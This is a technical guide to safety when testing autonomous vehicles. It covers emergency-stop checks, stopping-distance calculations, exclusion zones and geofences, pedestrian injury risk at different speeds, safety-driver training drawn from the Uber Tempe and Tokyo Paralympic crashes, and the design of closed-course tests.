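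These tests are too long to repeat every morning. The US Army's *Creation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Scenarios* (2020), which does cover autonomous vehicles, requires the team to verify the emergency stop and the driver's ability to take over, and to inspect the brakes, steering and acceleration. A practical check before each session might be:

1. With the wheels off the ground, press each stop button separately and confirm that it cuts the drive and applies the brakes.
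2. Switch off the radio transmitter without pressing its button, and time how long the brakes take to respond.
3. Reset each stop and confirm that the vehicle stays still until someone deliberately starts it.
4. On an empty stretch, drive at the highest speed planned for the session, trigger the radio stop at a marked line and measure how far the vehicle travels past it.
5. Cancel the session if that distance is longer than the site plan assumes.

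The speed in step 4 is essential because weak brakes are hard to notice at low speed. ARRNet's *UGV Manual Control Test Procedure v1.1* (2025), written for farm robots, describes a similar test in which the robot moves forward 5 m at 0.5 m/s and the tester commands a stop as its front crosses a line. At that speed, brakes that deliver 5 m/s² stop the robot in 2.5 cm and brakes half as strong stop it in 5 cm, a difference few people would notice. At 40 km/h, the same weakness would add about 12 m to the braking distance.

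### How an emergency stop fails

Radio interference can block a "stop" message, or block a "keep going" signal and halt the vehicle unnecessarily. The second failure is safer but could leave a vehicle stationary in front of a convoy. Both US Army procedures call for an instrument that shows which radio frequencies are in use. The 2010 procedure also warns that the team's own wireless data recorder may interfere with the vehicle, so the emergency stop needs another test after someone fits a new recorder.

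Dead zones are places where the signal is too weak. The Aberdeen procedure suggests using software to predict where the control link and the emergency-stop link will be marginal. The team needs to map both links, because their transmitters differ in power and frequency and so will have different dead zones. The predictions may miss a parked truck or a new metal building, so someone should drive the route manually with the receiver switched on before the first test.

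If the driving computer, the stop receiver and an electrically powered brake all share one battery, a single fault could leave the vehicle rolling with no way to stop it. The US Department of Defense asks designers to minimise such single-point and common-cause failures where they would create a High or Serious risk. The team can test for this by restraining the vehicle, disconnecting each power supply in turn and checking that the brakes come on.

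The on-board button, the radio stop and the safety driver's pedal may use separate wiring, but they usually act on the same brake pads. Worn pads would lengthen the stopping distance for all three, and so would ice, even with good pads. A team that treats them as three independent barriers is therefore counting the same brakes three times. A heavy load or a long descent can also weaken braking during a session, even if the brakes passed every check beforehand.

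### How far the vehicle can travel

The *safety distance* is the farthest the vehicle can travel between the start of a fault and standstill, plus a margin. If the vehicle holds a steady speed until the brakes take effect, the formula is:

*safety distance = speed × total delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + margin*

Speed is in metres per second, delay in seconds and deceleration in metres per second squared. The first part is the distance the vehicle covers before the brakes take effect, and the second is the braking distance.

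All inputs in this example are assumptions. A vehicle travels at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. The observer takes 1.5 s to notice the fault and press the button (measured reaction times are in the next section). The receiver waits 0.5 s before opening the circuit, and the brakes need 0.3 s to take hold. The total delay is 2.3 s.

On a dry paved surface, with braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle travels 25.6 m during the delay and 12.3 m while braking, for a total of about 38 m. Two-thirds of that distance comes from the delay, so cutting the delay by half a second would shorten the stopping distance more than increasing braking from 5 to 7 m/s².

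The US Army's 2010 procedure requires a harsher assumption. The distances to the front, sides and rear must allow for uncommanded movement at full throttle. The procedure gives no formula or distances, but the calculation can include a fault that accelerates the vehicle throughout the delay:

*travel during delay = speed × delay + ½ × acceleration × delay²*

*speed when braking begins = speed + acceleration × delay*

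The braking distance then uses the higher speed. The table gives the results before any margin, with the same 2.3 s delay throughout.

| Assumed case | Speed when braking begins, from 40 km/h | Total distance from 40 km/h | Total distance from 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady speed, braking at 5 m/s² | 40 km/h | 38 m | 16 m |
| Steady speed, braking at 3 m/s² on loose gravel | 40 km/h | 46 m | 18 m |
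| Fault accelerates the vehicle at 2 m/s², then braking at 5 m/s² | 57 km/h | 56 m | 28 m |

Halving the speed halves the distance covered during a delay at steady speed and cuts the braking distance to a quarter. On the paved surface, the total falls by more than half. The benefit is smaller for the accelerating fault, because it adds the same 17 km/h whatever the starting speed. Even a parked vehicle with this fault would travel about 7 m, so people should not stand in front of a parked vehicle while its drive is live.

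An acceleration of 2 m/s² is also low. An electric car that can reach 100 km/h in under six seconds accelerates at about 5 m/s². At that rate, the distance from 40 km/h rises to 90 m. The team should measure the vehicle's full acceleration, or fit a device that limits motor power independently of the driving software.

Slopes and surfaces also change the result. A 10% descent reduces deceleration by about 1 m/s². On the loose gravel, that would increase the distance at a steady 40 km/h from 46 m to 56 m. If the accelerating fault occurred on level gravel, the vehicle would need 72 m. The plan should use the worst combination possible on the actual route, with the vehicle fully loaded.

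The formula assumes that the observer notices the fault and the emergency stop works. If either assumption is wrong, the vehicle may keep going until it hits something, and only a barrier will limit how far it travels.

### Turning the distance into a site plan

The *exclusion zone* is the area that people must stay out of while the vehicle can move. The team draws it around the whole route because a fault can begin anywhere. In the example, the zone must extend at least 56 m, plus a margin, beyond the end of a straight.

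The safety distance must also extend sideways. If a steering fault turns the vehicle as sharply as its tyres allow, the assumed sideways acceleration is 5 m/s². At a steady 40 km/h, with the same delay and braking on pavement, the vehicle could end up about 23 m to the side of its lane. It could therefore hit spectators standing behind a rope at the edge of the track.

Exclusive use of the course keeps other vehicles out of the zone. The Aberdeen procedure advises against testing in a facility where other experimental systems are being tested. The US Army's 2020 procedure uses a formal risk assessment to determine whether the test needs exclusive use of the course and whether the vehicle needs a safety driver. This is more flexible, but the test officer needs a written reason for sharing the course.

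Where the site is too small for the full safety distance, solid barriers can make up for the shortfall, but cones and tape cannot because they don't stop a vehicle. The Aberdeen procedure calls for substantial barriers, such as concrete Jersey walls, between the operator and a vehicle on a control cable until the controller has proved reliable. The barrier has to be strong enough for the vehicle's weight and the speed it could reach in the worst fault, since a truck carries twice as much energy at 57 km/h as at 40 km/h. People should also stand back from the barrier, because a heavy impact may push it several metres.

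The Aberdeen procedure limits the test area to people essential to the test and keeps everyone else out until someone has made the vehicle safe and verified that it is safe to approach. It also bars unmanned vehicles from the test centre's ordinary roads, so crews must transport them between courses. Unloading needs its own protected area, because the vehicle could move as soon as someone switches it on.

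A vehicle that has stopped may still be dangerous, so the US Department of Defense advises treating it as unsafe until someone can verify a safe state. The remote display alone isn't enough to verify this. The US Army's 2010 procedure has testers compare the gear, brake and power settings on the display with independent instruments and their own observations. If the display could show "brake on" while the brake was off, the approach rule should require a physical check from the side, such as chocking the wheels.

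Observers need to see the vehicle and the people near it, stay within radio range and keep out of the vehicle's reach. One position rarely allows all of this over a long route. Two observers with overlapping views can cover a bend, provided both have stop buttons and the vehicle brakes when either presses one. Alternatively, an observer can follow in a chase vehicle, but its driver must leave enough room to stop if the test vehicle brakes suddenly. Cameras covering the whole course give the test director a wider view from a safe place, though any delay in the picture increases the safety distance needed.

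### Software boundaries and their position error

A software boundary, or *geofence*, is a line on the vehicle's digital map where the system must stop the vehicle. The system can react faster than an observer, but the vehicle still needs room to brake.

A truck approaching the edge of the course at 40 km/h needs about 18 m to stop on pavement if a boundary monitor applies the brakes after an assumed delay of 0.5 s. If the truck's recorded position could be wrong by 1 m, it needs 19 m. Systems often record position at the centre of the vehicle, so a truck 9 m long needs another 4.5 m for its front half. The software boundary therefore has to be about 23.5 m inside the physical edge.

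The position error should be measured on the course. The US Army's 2020 procedure calls for satellite positioning with a resolution of 1 m, and for test instruments that locate the vehicle's centre to within a fifth of its width, or half a metre for a truck 2.5 m wide. These figures apply to the instruments that record the test and do not show how accurately the truck's own system estimates its position. Trees and tall buildings can make satellite positions much less accurate.

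A geofence's boundary monitor also needs some independence from the driving software. If both use the same faulty position, neither will detect that the truck has left the permitted area. A separate positioning receiver would help. The US Department of Defense describes a suitable arrangement, in which a simple, predictable monitor checks a complex system and a recovery function takes over when the system goes outside its limits. Engineers can test such a monitor far more thoroughly than they can test learned driving software.

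Even a perfect geofence protects only the people outside it. A soldier standing on the approved route needs some other protection.

### What a speed cap buys

A speed cap shortens the stopping distance and reduces the harm if the vehicle still hits someone. The best recent American figures come from Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*. They analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Severe crashes are more likely to enter crash databases, so they weighted the cases to match the national pattern. They fitted curves relating injury to impact speed.

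Their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, published several points from these curves in *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024). The table combines them with death risks at 24 and 40 km/h, calculated from the study's formula for an average adult and an average vehicle height.

| Speed at impact | Risk of death | Risk of serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
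| 24 km/h (15 mph) | Under 1% | 10% |
| 32 km/h (20 mph) | 1% | 18% |
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | About 3% | 32% |
| 56 km/h (35 mph) | 19% | 67% |

If a fault begins on a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h when someone is standing 30 m ahead, the vehicle will hit them even if its speed stays steady. On pavement, it travels 25.6 m before it starts to brake and hits the person at about 32 km/h, which carries a 1% risk of death according to the table. With the accelerating fault, it reaches the person before the brakes take effect, at about 56 km/h, and the risk rises to 19%. If the vehicle is travelling at 20 km/h when the fault begins, it stops short of the person in both cases, but by less than 2 m with the accelerating fault.

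The speed cap has to work during the fault, but if the driving software enforces it, the fault that opens the throttle may also remove the cap. An independent limiter that held the vehicle at 20 km/h throughout would reduce the distance for the accelerating fault from 28 m to 16 m.

The curves are quite uncertain at the speeds that matter most on a test site. Monfort and Mueller estimate that the risk of death reaches 10% at 50 km/h. Tefft's *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), which used crashes from 1994 to 1998, puts that speed at 39 km/h, and a German analysis published in 2022 puts it at 56 km/h. Monfort and Mueller were surprised to find a lower risk at these speeds than in the 1990s, because they had expected today's larger American vehicles to be deadlier. A cautious planner would use Tefft's curve, on which a vehicle at 40 km/h has about a one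 in ten chance of killing the person it hits.

Vehicle shape adds to the uncertainty. At 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury was 52% for a car of median height and 91% for a pickup of median height, whose front was about 33 cm higher. The estimated risk of death was also higher for taller vehicles, but the effect was not statistically significant. Height mattered much less at low speeds. The risk of serious injury reached 10% at 25 km/h for the car and 23 km/h for the pickup.

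No curve in the study covers a flat-fronted shuttle, an army truck or a child. Taller vehicles tend to knock people forwards into the vehicle's path, where the wheels may run them over. A programme can reasonably use the curves to compare speeds, but it shouldn't promise a base commander that a truck at 24 km/h has less than a 1% chance of killing someone it hits.

### What survives on an active base

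The team can use all of these measures together on a closed course, but on an active base it loses most of those that keep people at a distance.

| Measure | On an active base |
|---|---|
| On-board stop and fail-safe brakes | Work as on a closed course |
| Radio stop | Works, but buildings and other radios make reception less reliable |
| Speed cap | Works, and matters more because people are closer |
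| Exclusion zone and exclusive use | Possible only while the commander closes the road |
| Solid barriers | Useful at fixed places, such as beside a playground |
| Entry control | Keeps strangers off the base, but not residents off the road |
| Outside observers | Can cover a junction or short stretch; a longer route needs a chase vehicle |
| Software boundary | Keeps the vehicle on its route, but does not protect people there |

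The most serious loss is the exclusion zone. A shuttle travelling at 24 km/h needs about 20 m to stop, given the assumed 2.3 s delay and braking at 5 m/s². On a street with pavements, people routinely walk within 2 m of the shuttle's side. The guards would have to clear the street before every trip to keep everyone beyond the safety distance.

Closing a road can restore the zone for a morning, giving the team time for high-speed braking, tests after a software update and anything else that might make the vehicle behave unpredictably. The closure has to include side entrances and footpaths, and someone must check that the road is empty before the vehicle moves, because residents may not have read the notice.

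The US Army expects some tests to mix soldiers and unmanned vehicles, and its *Categorical Exclusion (CE)* for robotic vehicles includes manoeuvres with soldiers on foot on existing test grids and training ranges. The exclusion concerns how much environmental paperwork a test needs, so it is not evidence that the vehicle is safe near people. A training range is also easier to clear than a street of family houses.

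When the road is open, an independent sensor and brake can make up for some of the lost distance because they don't wait for a person to react. Assuming they respond in 0.5 s, the shuttle at 24 km/h stops in about 8 m instead of 20 m. ASTM's *standard test method grid video obstacle measurement* can be used to check this type of protection. It measures how much kinetic energy an unmanned ground vehicle loses when an object appears in its path within the range at which its safety sensors should detect the object and stop the vehicle. A shuttle that has lost three-quarters of its kinetic energy is still moving at half its original speed, so a team should ask for the impact speed as well as the percentage of energy lost.

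A safety driver has too little time to stop for someone who steps out just ahead of the shuttle, and at 24 km/h even the automatic brake in this example would not stop it in time for a person 3 m away. The team can lower the speed near parked vehicles and crossings, or move the route. At 10 km/h, the automatic brake would stop the shuttle in just over 2 m. A safety driver would still need to see the person approaching the kerb and slow down beforehand.

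## Choosing, training and checking the human supervisor

On a base road open to pedestrians, a safety driver may have to slow the shuttle before anyone has stepped off the kerb. A driver who has just spent an hour watching the vehicle drive correctly can easily miss that moment. The risk rating for the base shuttle was based on a driver missing only one in 20 dangerous errors, and a programme has to check whether its own drivers are that good.

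### Watch, notice, decide, act

A supervisor has to watch the road and the vehicle, notice when something is wrong, decide whether to intervene, and then brake, steer or press the emergency stop. Time lost at any step adds to the distance the vehicle travels before it stops.

A supervisor takes longer to decide than an ordinary driver does. A driver who sees a child near the road can simply brake, but a supervisor first has to judge whether the system has detected the child and will brake without help. Often the only reliable sign is that the vehicle starts to slow.

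Waiting for that sign can use up all the time available. Suppose a shuttle travels at 24 km/h and its software normally brakes gently, at 2 m/s². To stop for a soldier standing in the road, the software must start braking about 11 m away. At that point the safety driver sees that the shuttle isn't slowing. If the driver takes one second to react, the brakes take 0.3 s to take hold and the shuttle then slows at 5 m/s², it needs about 13 m to stop, so it hits the soldier at about 16 km/h.

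The team can fix this without finding a faster driver. If the software brakes at 1 m/s² instead, it has to start braking 22 m away, and a driver who reacts at that point can stop with 9 m to spare. The team can also mark a braking point before each crossing and tell the driver to brake if the shuttle passes the mark without slowing when someone is in the way.

Vehicle records from a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, give some real reaction times. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian there in 2018, and the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes these timings for the safety driver:

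| Start | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| An alert that the system was disengaging, 19 minutes before the crash | She took manual control | 3 s |
| She looked up from her phone, just before the crash | She began to steer | About 1 s |
| She looked up from her phone, just before the crash | She braked | About 1.7 s |

She may not have hurried the first time, because nothing suggests an emergency. Three reactions by one person are a poor basis for a site plan, but they suggest the 1.5 s allowed for an outside observer in the previous section could be too short. With 3 s instead, the stopping distance from 40 km/h on dry pavement rises from 38 m to about 55 m. A team should time its own supervisors on a closed course and plan around their slower reactions rather than the average.

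### What each supervisor can see and do

The table compares supervisors who each watch one vehicle. The distances use the previous section's assumptions for dry pavement and a 1.5 s reaction time for every supervisor. They also include a 0.5 s delay before the radio stop acts for the observer and the remote supervisor, and a further 0.3 s picture delay for the remote supervisor.

| | Safety driver | Outside observer | Remote supervisor |
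|---|---|---|---|
| View | The road ahead and the mirrors, but little close to the bodywork | The vehicle and the people around it, until something blocks the view | Only what the cameras cover |
| Controls | Steering and brakes | Usually only a stop button | A stop button, and sometimes steering |
| Distance to stop from 40 km/h | 32 m | 38 m | 41 m |
| Personal risk | A crash or a hard stop | Being hit, or crashing a chase vehicle | None from the vehicle |

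The delays matter less than whether the supervisor is paying attention, since looking away for two seconds adds 22 m to the stopping distance at this speed. Personal risk does not guarantee attention either. The safety driver in Tempe was inside the car but was not paying attention, and was unhurt, as one would expect when a large car hits a pedestrian.

Observers outside the vehicle are common in military tests. At Fort Hood in 2022, a safety observer followed each robotic combat vehicle, according to Military Times. "We need to move away from that," said Lieutenant Colonel Chris Orlowski, the Army's project manager, who wants vehicles that are provably safe. An army can't assign an observer to every robot in combat, but that doesn't justify removing observers from tests before someone has proved the vehicles safe.

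Remote supervisors have much less guidance. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), usually called J3018, leaves them out because "too little is published or known" about testing with remote supervisors. The British guide, BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (2021), or PAS 1884, covers operators inside or outside the vehicle, but only if they can see it directly. TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs* found that companies use the terms for remote operation inconsistently. A base commander who hears that a shuttle has "remote operation" should therefore ask whether anyone watches it continuously and can stop it.

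If one remote supervisor is responsible for several vehicles, each goes unwatched part of the time. Someone who watches four vehicles on four screens, looking at each for two seconds in turn, leaves each vehicle unwatched for six seconds at a time, which is longer than the last glance at a phone before the death in Tempe. With two vehicles the gap is only two seconds, but a problem with one would hold the supervisor's attention and leave the other unwatched until the problem was over.

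Alarms help only with problems the system can detect. A programme that relies on the supervisor to notice pedestrians the system misses should therefore assign one supervisor to each moving vehicle. A person who oversees several vehicles is closer to a dispatcher, and the risk assessment should not count on them to spot a pedestrian in time.

### The death in Tempe, 2018

Uber's test car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system, running on a mapped 11.2-mile loop at up to 45 mph. The safety driver was alone in the car. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road where there was no crossing.

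| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
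| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The supervisor braked 0.7 s after the impact. The system had never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road.

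An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. The NTSB accepted that even a careful driver might not have seen the woman while the car was in a bend. But the car left the bend 3.9 s before impact, about 74 m from the point of impact, and a driver who started braking hard within the next 1.9 s would have stopped in time. A driver would have had 3.5 s to start braking if the time is counted from the first radar detection.

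The safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 s without a break. She looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash.

The supervisor's record suggested she was well suited to the job. She had completed at least three weeks of training, driven this loop 73 times in autonomous mode and earned a performance award. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening.

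Several of the company's decisions left her as almost the only protection:

- Uber suppressed hard braking for one second because false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing. The system gave the driver no alert when this second began. If its permitted braking could not prevent the crash, it would not brake hard merely to reduce the impact speed.
- Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly.
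- In autumn 2017, Uber removed the second person from its cars. A tablet had made it easier to record events, and a crew of one allowed the company to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two.
- Managers rarely reviewed the cabin video. The few checks they made, usually after a complaint, found 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash.

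The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing the road while impaired by drugs.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber had previously turned this braking off because of radar interference, which it then prevented by changing the radar frequency.

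### Does attention fall as the vehicle improves?

Uber's record offers some support for supervised testing. Its test cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the crash. Uber listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across all its test sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the others, the safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car, which shows that safety drivers do step in but that taking over can itself cause a crash.

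A safe record built this way depends on the supervisor staying alert, and people are bad at watching for rare failures. They monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works, which psychologists call *automation complacency*. The NTSB cites evidence of it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also cites 1982 work by Davies and Parasuraman, which found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

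The effect could cancel out the benefit of better software. At the invented rates used for the base shuttle, the software makes one dangerous error every 100 km and the supervisor misses one in 20, so an error gets past the supervisor every 2,000 km. Suppose the developer then improves the software tenfold, to one error every 1,000 km. If the supervisor now misses half the errors, one still gets through every 2,000 km. If the supervisor has stopped watching altogether, one gets through every 1,000 km, twice as often as before the improvement.

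Some readers will object that the Tempe driver was breaking the rules. She had put her phone in the console before the trip began, and watching television is enough to explain why she didn't see the road. On that view, the remedy is to hire better people and dismiss those who misbehave.

The NTSB described her behaviour as deliberate, but also called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Both can be true. People rarely watch television while driving an ordinary car through a city at night, and a driver who has completed the same loop dozens of times may come to believe that nothing will happen. The 18 other phone violations also make it hard to blame one unusual employee. Neither this evidence nor the investigators' research summary shows how much attention falls per thousand uneventful kilometres.

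Supervision reduces risk, but the evidence is still strong enough to reject the claim that it makes testing safe however poor the vehicle is. The reduction can also shrink without any sign of this in the test record, so a programme that wants to continue counting on it has to keep testing its supervisors.

### The collision in the Paralympic village, 2021

A supervisor can be looking at a hazard and still make the wrong decision. This happened on 26 August 2021 in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics, a restricted site where Toyota's e-Palette shuttles drove among pedestrians. A shuttle hit a visually impaired athlete who was walking alone.

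Toyota (2021) published its analysis four days later. The shuttle was turning right at a junction without traffic lights when it detected a person and stopped. The safety driver checked that conditions were safe and restarted it, then checked around the junction and began to slow it manually. The sensors detected an approaching pedestrian and triggered the automatic brakes, and the driver also applied the emergency brake. The shuttle hit the athlete before it had fully stopped.

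According to US DOT's *Add Auditory-Warning Systems to AV Shuttles to Ensure Pedestrian Safety* (2023), which draws on press reports, the shuttle was moving at 1 to 2 km/h. The driver had seen the athlete but assumed he would stop. The athlete's cuts and bruises kept him from competing, which shows that a heavy vehicle can hurt someone who has no warning or time to brace, even at less than walking pace.

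Toyota concluded that pedestrians, drivers and guides could not keep such a junction safe unless they worked together. Only two guides were on duty there, too few to follow everyone moving in different directions, and they had no adequate way to coordinate with the driver. Service resumed on 31 August with these changes:

- The safety drivers took over acceleration, braking and stopping.
- Toyota made the shuttles' warning sound louder and added crew.
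- The organisers increased the number of guides at junctions from 6 to over 20 and assigned some to vehicles and others to pedestrians.
- The guides used a system of signals in place of traffic lights.

The guides probably mattered most. Giving the driver manual control made it clear who was responsible for moving off, but restarting the shuttle had already depended on the driver's judgement. In its analysis, Toyota also doesn't explain what the driver checked before restarting or for how long. The louder warning helps a blind pedestrian somewhat, but not someone who is deaf or wearing headphones.

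The restart deserves its own procedure because the vehicle has usually stopped for a reason, and the reason may still be nearby. The emergency stop already needs a separate reset and restart under ISO 13850. A similar rule for ordinary stops with people nearby might be:

1. Keep the vehicle stationary until the supervisor releases it, even if the software reports a clear road.
2. Find the person or object that caused the stop. If nobody can find it, treat the stop as unexplained and investigate before moving.
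3. Assume that anyone walking towards the vehicle's path will keep walking. Wait until they have crossed, or have stopped and a guide or crew member has confirmed that they will wait.
4. Look along the whole path the vehicle is about to take, including the inside of a turn.
5. Where there is a guide or second crew member, wait for their "clear" as well. Either person can refuse.
6. Move off at walking pace with a foot over the brake, and stop again if anyone approaches.

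This will make the shuttle slow at busy junctions. If the waits become too long, it is better to move the route, because drivers under pressure to keep to a timetable will shorten the checks.

### Selection and training

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019) gives the most detailed public guidance on choosing safety drivers. It asks for at least three years' driving experience, no serious traffic offence in the past three years, a driving assessment, a drug test and a background check. It also advises interviewers to look for someone who is interested in the technology but not "naively confident" in it, and who expects the vehicle to fail.

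These checks can screen out clearly unsuitable people, but they don't predict who will still be watching the road after forty uneventful hours. On a military base, a programme should also consider rank. A private may hesitate to halt a demonstration with a colonel aboard, so the commander should tell everyone beforehand that the safety driver may stop the vehicle without asking permission.

According to SAE International, the current version of J3018, from December 2020, incorporated the consortium's guidance and changed the document from an information report to a recommended practice. It applies to public roads and excludes closed-course testing. PAS 1884 suits a base better because, according to BSI, it covers private land and observers outside the vehicle as well as safety drivers. PAS 1884 dates from 2021 and its companion specification, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated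 vehicle testing and trials*, from 2026, so a programme using both should check that they still agree. None of these documents certifies that a particular driver is competent.

AVSC recommends training in stages. Candidates start in a classroom, then drive the vehicle manually on a closed course, where they practise emergency manoeuvres. Next, they supervise the automated driving system while actors carry out scripted movements, to learn how the vehicle normally behaves. The instructor then causes failures on purpose, known as injected faults. Candidates must pass a written test and a closed-course assessment before they supervise on a public road, at first with an experienced colleague.

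For a base shuttle, the instructor might make the software ignore a moving dummy, drift towards the kerb or set off while a passenger is still boarding. The instructor keeps a separate emergency stop and records the time from the start of the fault to the driver's first action. The consortium says nobody should ever inject faults on public roads. A base should treat any road that residents can enter as public, and run these exercises only on a closed stretch.

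Testing drivers with faults they expect measures their reaction time but shows little about their attention. To test attention, the instructor has to introduce faults without warning during long, routine sessions, including the last half-hour of a shift. If drivers correct all of 59 such faults, the team can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20 under those conditions. This rate is an average for the group, so it could mask one poor driver.

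Even that result will probably overstate the drivers' performance, because people watch more closely when they have met several faults in a week than when their vehicle hasn't failed for months. The team can reduce the problem by spacing the faults far apart and continuing the exercises throughout the trial. AVSC also asks for regular refresher training, which lets drivers practise skills they seldom need on the road.

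### Shifts, crews and cameras

AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the route and the maturity of the system. It acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for test drivers and points to legal limits for pilots and truck drivers, which are mostly between 8 and 11 hours. Those limits are a poor guide because truck drivers have to keep steering, while a safety driver may do nothing for an hour. After the crash, Uber limited safety drivers to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two hours.

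Shorter shifts mainly address fatigue, but the Tempe driver had been driving for less than an hour when the crash happened. A base programme could start with the two-hour limit and check whether supervisors react more slowly to the hidden faults during that time. If they do, the team should lower the limit.

A second crew member can record events and watch the road from another seat, so the driver has only one job. AVSC recommends a crew of at least two in early testing. It says that either person should be free to raise a concern and that they should talk only about the safe operation of the vehicle. Unrelated conversation would be a distraction. Two people can also each assume that the other is watching, so the team should write down who watches what.

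The consortium recommends the second person for early testing, when the vehicle fails often and the driver has good reason to stay alert. This fits poorly with its warning that staying vigilant gets harder as failures become rarer, which is when many programmes will want to save the second salary. Before dropping the second person because the vehicle has improved, a team should repeat the hidden-fault test with drivers working alone.

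Cameras can check whether the driver is looking at the road. AVSC recommends real-time warnings or, failing that, regular reviews of the recordings. It also advises using mature monitoring technology, to avoid testing the driver monitor and the driving system together on a public road. Warnings have to come early enough to help. If a chime sounds only after the driver has looked away for three seconds, a shuttle at 24 km/h has already travelled 20 m.

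Managers may need to review only a little video to spot an inattentive driver. The Tempe driver was looking down for about a third of the time that the car was moving. A manager who checked five random moments from that time would have had about an 87% chance of seeing her look down at least once. A single downward look proves little, but it would have been a reason to watch more of the recording. Managers should choose trips at random, because waiting for complaints will miss drivers whose colleagues never report them.

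An outside body can check whether the managers are doing this. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the procedures that the developer Argo AI used to select, train and oversee its test drivers, according to a 2021 announcement from AVSC. An audit like this can confirm that a programme has sound procedures, but checking whether the drivers follow them requires the recordings and the hidden-fault results.

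A camera also can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention. A driver can face forwards for two hours, set off no warnings and still fail to react when the shuttle doesn't slow for a soldier. The only way to discover this before a real fault occurs is to inject one deliberately.

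## Designing and running the closed-course tests

Once the safeguards work and the supervisors have passed their own tests, the team can start finding out what the vehicle gets wrong. On a closed course, the team can put a dummy in the vehicle's path a hundred times, controlling the vehicle's speed and the lighting. It has time for only a few hundred of the several hundred thousand possible runs, so it has to choose them carefully and decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

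This section's main example is TOP 02-2-547, the US Army's 2020 procedure discussed in the section on safety distances. It describes tests on a controlled site for vehicles that may later use public infrastructure, from motorways to car parks. Programme staff should ask the Army Test and Evaluation Command whether a newer edition has replaced it.

### Before the first run

The team starts by measuring how the vehicle accelerates, brakes and steers without its driving software. These measurements let the team distinguish a software fault from a limitation of the vehicle. Suppose a shuttle at 24 km/h hits a dummy that stood in plain view 15 m ahead. If the shuttle's brakes can stop it in under 5 m from that speed, weak brakes didn't cause the collision.

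Next, the team records every hardware and software version and leaves them unchanged during testing. It also sets the tyre pressures, load and sensor alignment. If a camera is misaligned by one degree, the vehicle could calculate the position of a soldier 40 m away with a sideways error of about 70 cm.

The team then inspects the brakes and steering, and checks the emergency stop and driver takeover as described earlier. The procedure also requires an accurate digital model of the course. The team can compare this model with the vehicle's own map of its surroundings to find errors, such as a missing kerb or a wall that doesn't exist, before they cause an accident.

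### Starting with an empty road

The first run uses a straight, dry road in clear daylight, with no obstacle. If the vehicle drifts out of its lane here, it is not ready for a test with a dummy. The procedure sets the speed that best suits the vehicle's intended job, but a cautious team could start at walking pace and work up to it.

Later runs vary the speed, weather, road, light and obstacles, and the team uses any weakness it finds to choose further runs. The procedure leaves the decision to move on to the test officer. Changing one thing at a time makes failures easier to explain. For a base shuttle, the order might be:

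1. Drive the empty road at 10 km/h, then at 24 km/h.
2. Stand an adult-sized dummy in the lane.
3. Move the dummy across the lane at walking pace.
4. Replace it with a child-sized dummy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at night, then on a wet road by day.
6. Repeat them at night on a wet road.
7. Turn right at a junction with a dummy on the crossing.

If a shuttle stops for a dummy by day and hits it at night, with everything else the same, darkness is the likely cause. Success in easy conditions is a poor predictor of success in harder ones. In simulations reported in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a steering model trained only in clear conditions kept almost exactly to its lane in clear weather but failed in fog, at night and in low sun.

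The labels can also be misleading. The procedure defines fog as visibility below 0.625 miles (about 1 km), so a run with 900 m of visibility would count as a fog test even though that fog would hardly affect a shuttle that needs 20 m to stop. It defines night as less than 1 lux, which is darker than most streets with working lamps. The team should therefore record the measured visibility, light and rainfall alongside the label.

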